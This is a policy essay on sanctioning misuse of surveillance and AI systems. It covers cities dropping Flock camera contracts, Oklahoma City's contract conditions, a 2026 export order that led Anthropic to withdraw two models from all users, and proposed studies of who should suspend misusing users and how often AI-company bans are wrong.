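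Residents can also press a city to leave the system. The law professor Andrew Ferguson told Security Management that more than 80 communities had rejected or backed out of Flock contracts by August 2026. He called this the "first sustained rejection" of a police surveillance system in recent years. *Pea Ridge Police Department to end use of Flock technology* (Mahmoud, 2026) reports that police in Pea Ridge, Arkansas, decided in July to stop using Flock after a public backlash.

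One city's decision can influence another's. *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), which advised Berkeley's council about Flock in March, cited a police chief's decision to shut down all 30 of another city's cameras. Eighty communities are few compared with Flock's roughly 7,000 police customers, and some of the 80 had never signed a contract. But Flock announced amid this backlash that previously optional safeguards would be compulsory, so the cancellations probably affected departments that stayed with Flock.

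Cancelling the contract is a blunt way to deal with one bad officer. It stops the city's cameras from recording its residents, which may be what they want, but it doesn't discipline anyone. Residents are still recorded when they drive past the next town's cameras, and their own city has lost its influence over the provider.

Oklahoma City tried to use its contract as leverage instead. Its police had suspended a sergeant for three days without pay and put him on disciplinary probation for a year after months of personal searches. In a second case, they took "corrective action" that they would not describe, according to The Black Wall Street Times' *Oklahoma City renews Flock surveillance camera contract despite privacy concerns* (2026). The council renewed the contract by five votes to three but added conditions for the first time, according to Oklahoma City Free Press' *City Council votes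 to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*.

Oklahoma City Free Press' *City to vote on sweeping 'guardrails' for Flock cameras* reported that a city memo had proposed regular reviews of searches and discipline for inappropriate access. A requirement to discipline officers would change little by itself, because the police could argue that three days' suspension already meets it. The council would gain more by requiring the department to publish each penalty before the next renewal. Ferguson proposed a stronger condition, that police who break the rules "forfeit use of the technology". For that to work, someone other than the police would have to decide whether they had broken the rules.

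### Withdrawing a model from everyone

A government can go further and make a provider cut off all its operators. The US export control order of 12 June 2026 covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't separate them from its other users, so it withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone until 1 July.

The order was about foreign users' access to the models, not misuse by a particular operator. But the provider had no way to cut off only those users, so American hospitals and software firms lost the models too. An authority with the power to stop a system can cause the same problem whenever the provider can't stop only part of it.

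If a provider has 7,000 operators and one is misusing its system, suspending that operator for 19 days removes 19 operator-days of use, while shutting down the whole system for the same period removes 133,000. The shutdown also weakens operators' incentive to behave well, since a firm that checks its users carefully loses as much access as one that checks nobody. Defenders may lose a tool they need during an attack, and the attacker can switch to another company's model.

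A regulator will hesitate to impose a sanction as disruptive as shutting down the shared system. Operators know this, so the threat may not deter the one operator it is meant for. A shutdown makes sense when the danger lies in the system itself, for example if someone publishes a reliable way around a model's safeguards or steals a key that opens every account. Suspending one operator would then leave the same weakness open at the other 6,999.

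### Testing who should hold the power to suspend

Researchers could compare how departments, providers and state investigators respond to alerts by giving reviewers from each the same 300 closed cases. An outside body should have investigated every case and cleared the officer in some of them. The reviewers would see only the evidence available on the day of the first alert and say whether they would lock the account. Researchers could then count how many cases of real misuse each group missed and how many innocent officers it would have locked out. At least 50 of the cases should involve a chief or an administrator, because a department might judge junior officers well and its own leaders badly.

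A paper exercise can't show how quickly people would act on a real alert, or whether they would have the courage to. To measure this, Flock would have to publish how long after each alert the first human review, any lock and the final decision came, and how many improper searches the user made in the meantime. If most departments act within a day except when the suspect runs the department, they could keep the power to suspend users, and a state body could handle cases against their leaders. If many take weeks, Flock should be able to briefly lock a user out without the department's approval, with an appeal to someone outside both the company and the department.

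An AI company's bans need a different check. Independent reviewers could examine 1,000 of Anthropic's bans, chosen at random from all bans, appealed or not. They would find about four mistakes if the error rate were 0.4%, and about 106 if it were 10.6%. The sample should over-represent bans on organisations, because those affect the most people and a random draw might contain hardly any. If the reviewers found close to 106 mistakes, Anthropic should not be the only judge of appeals against its own bans.
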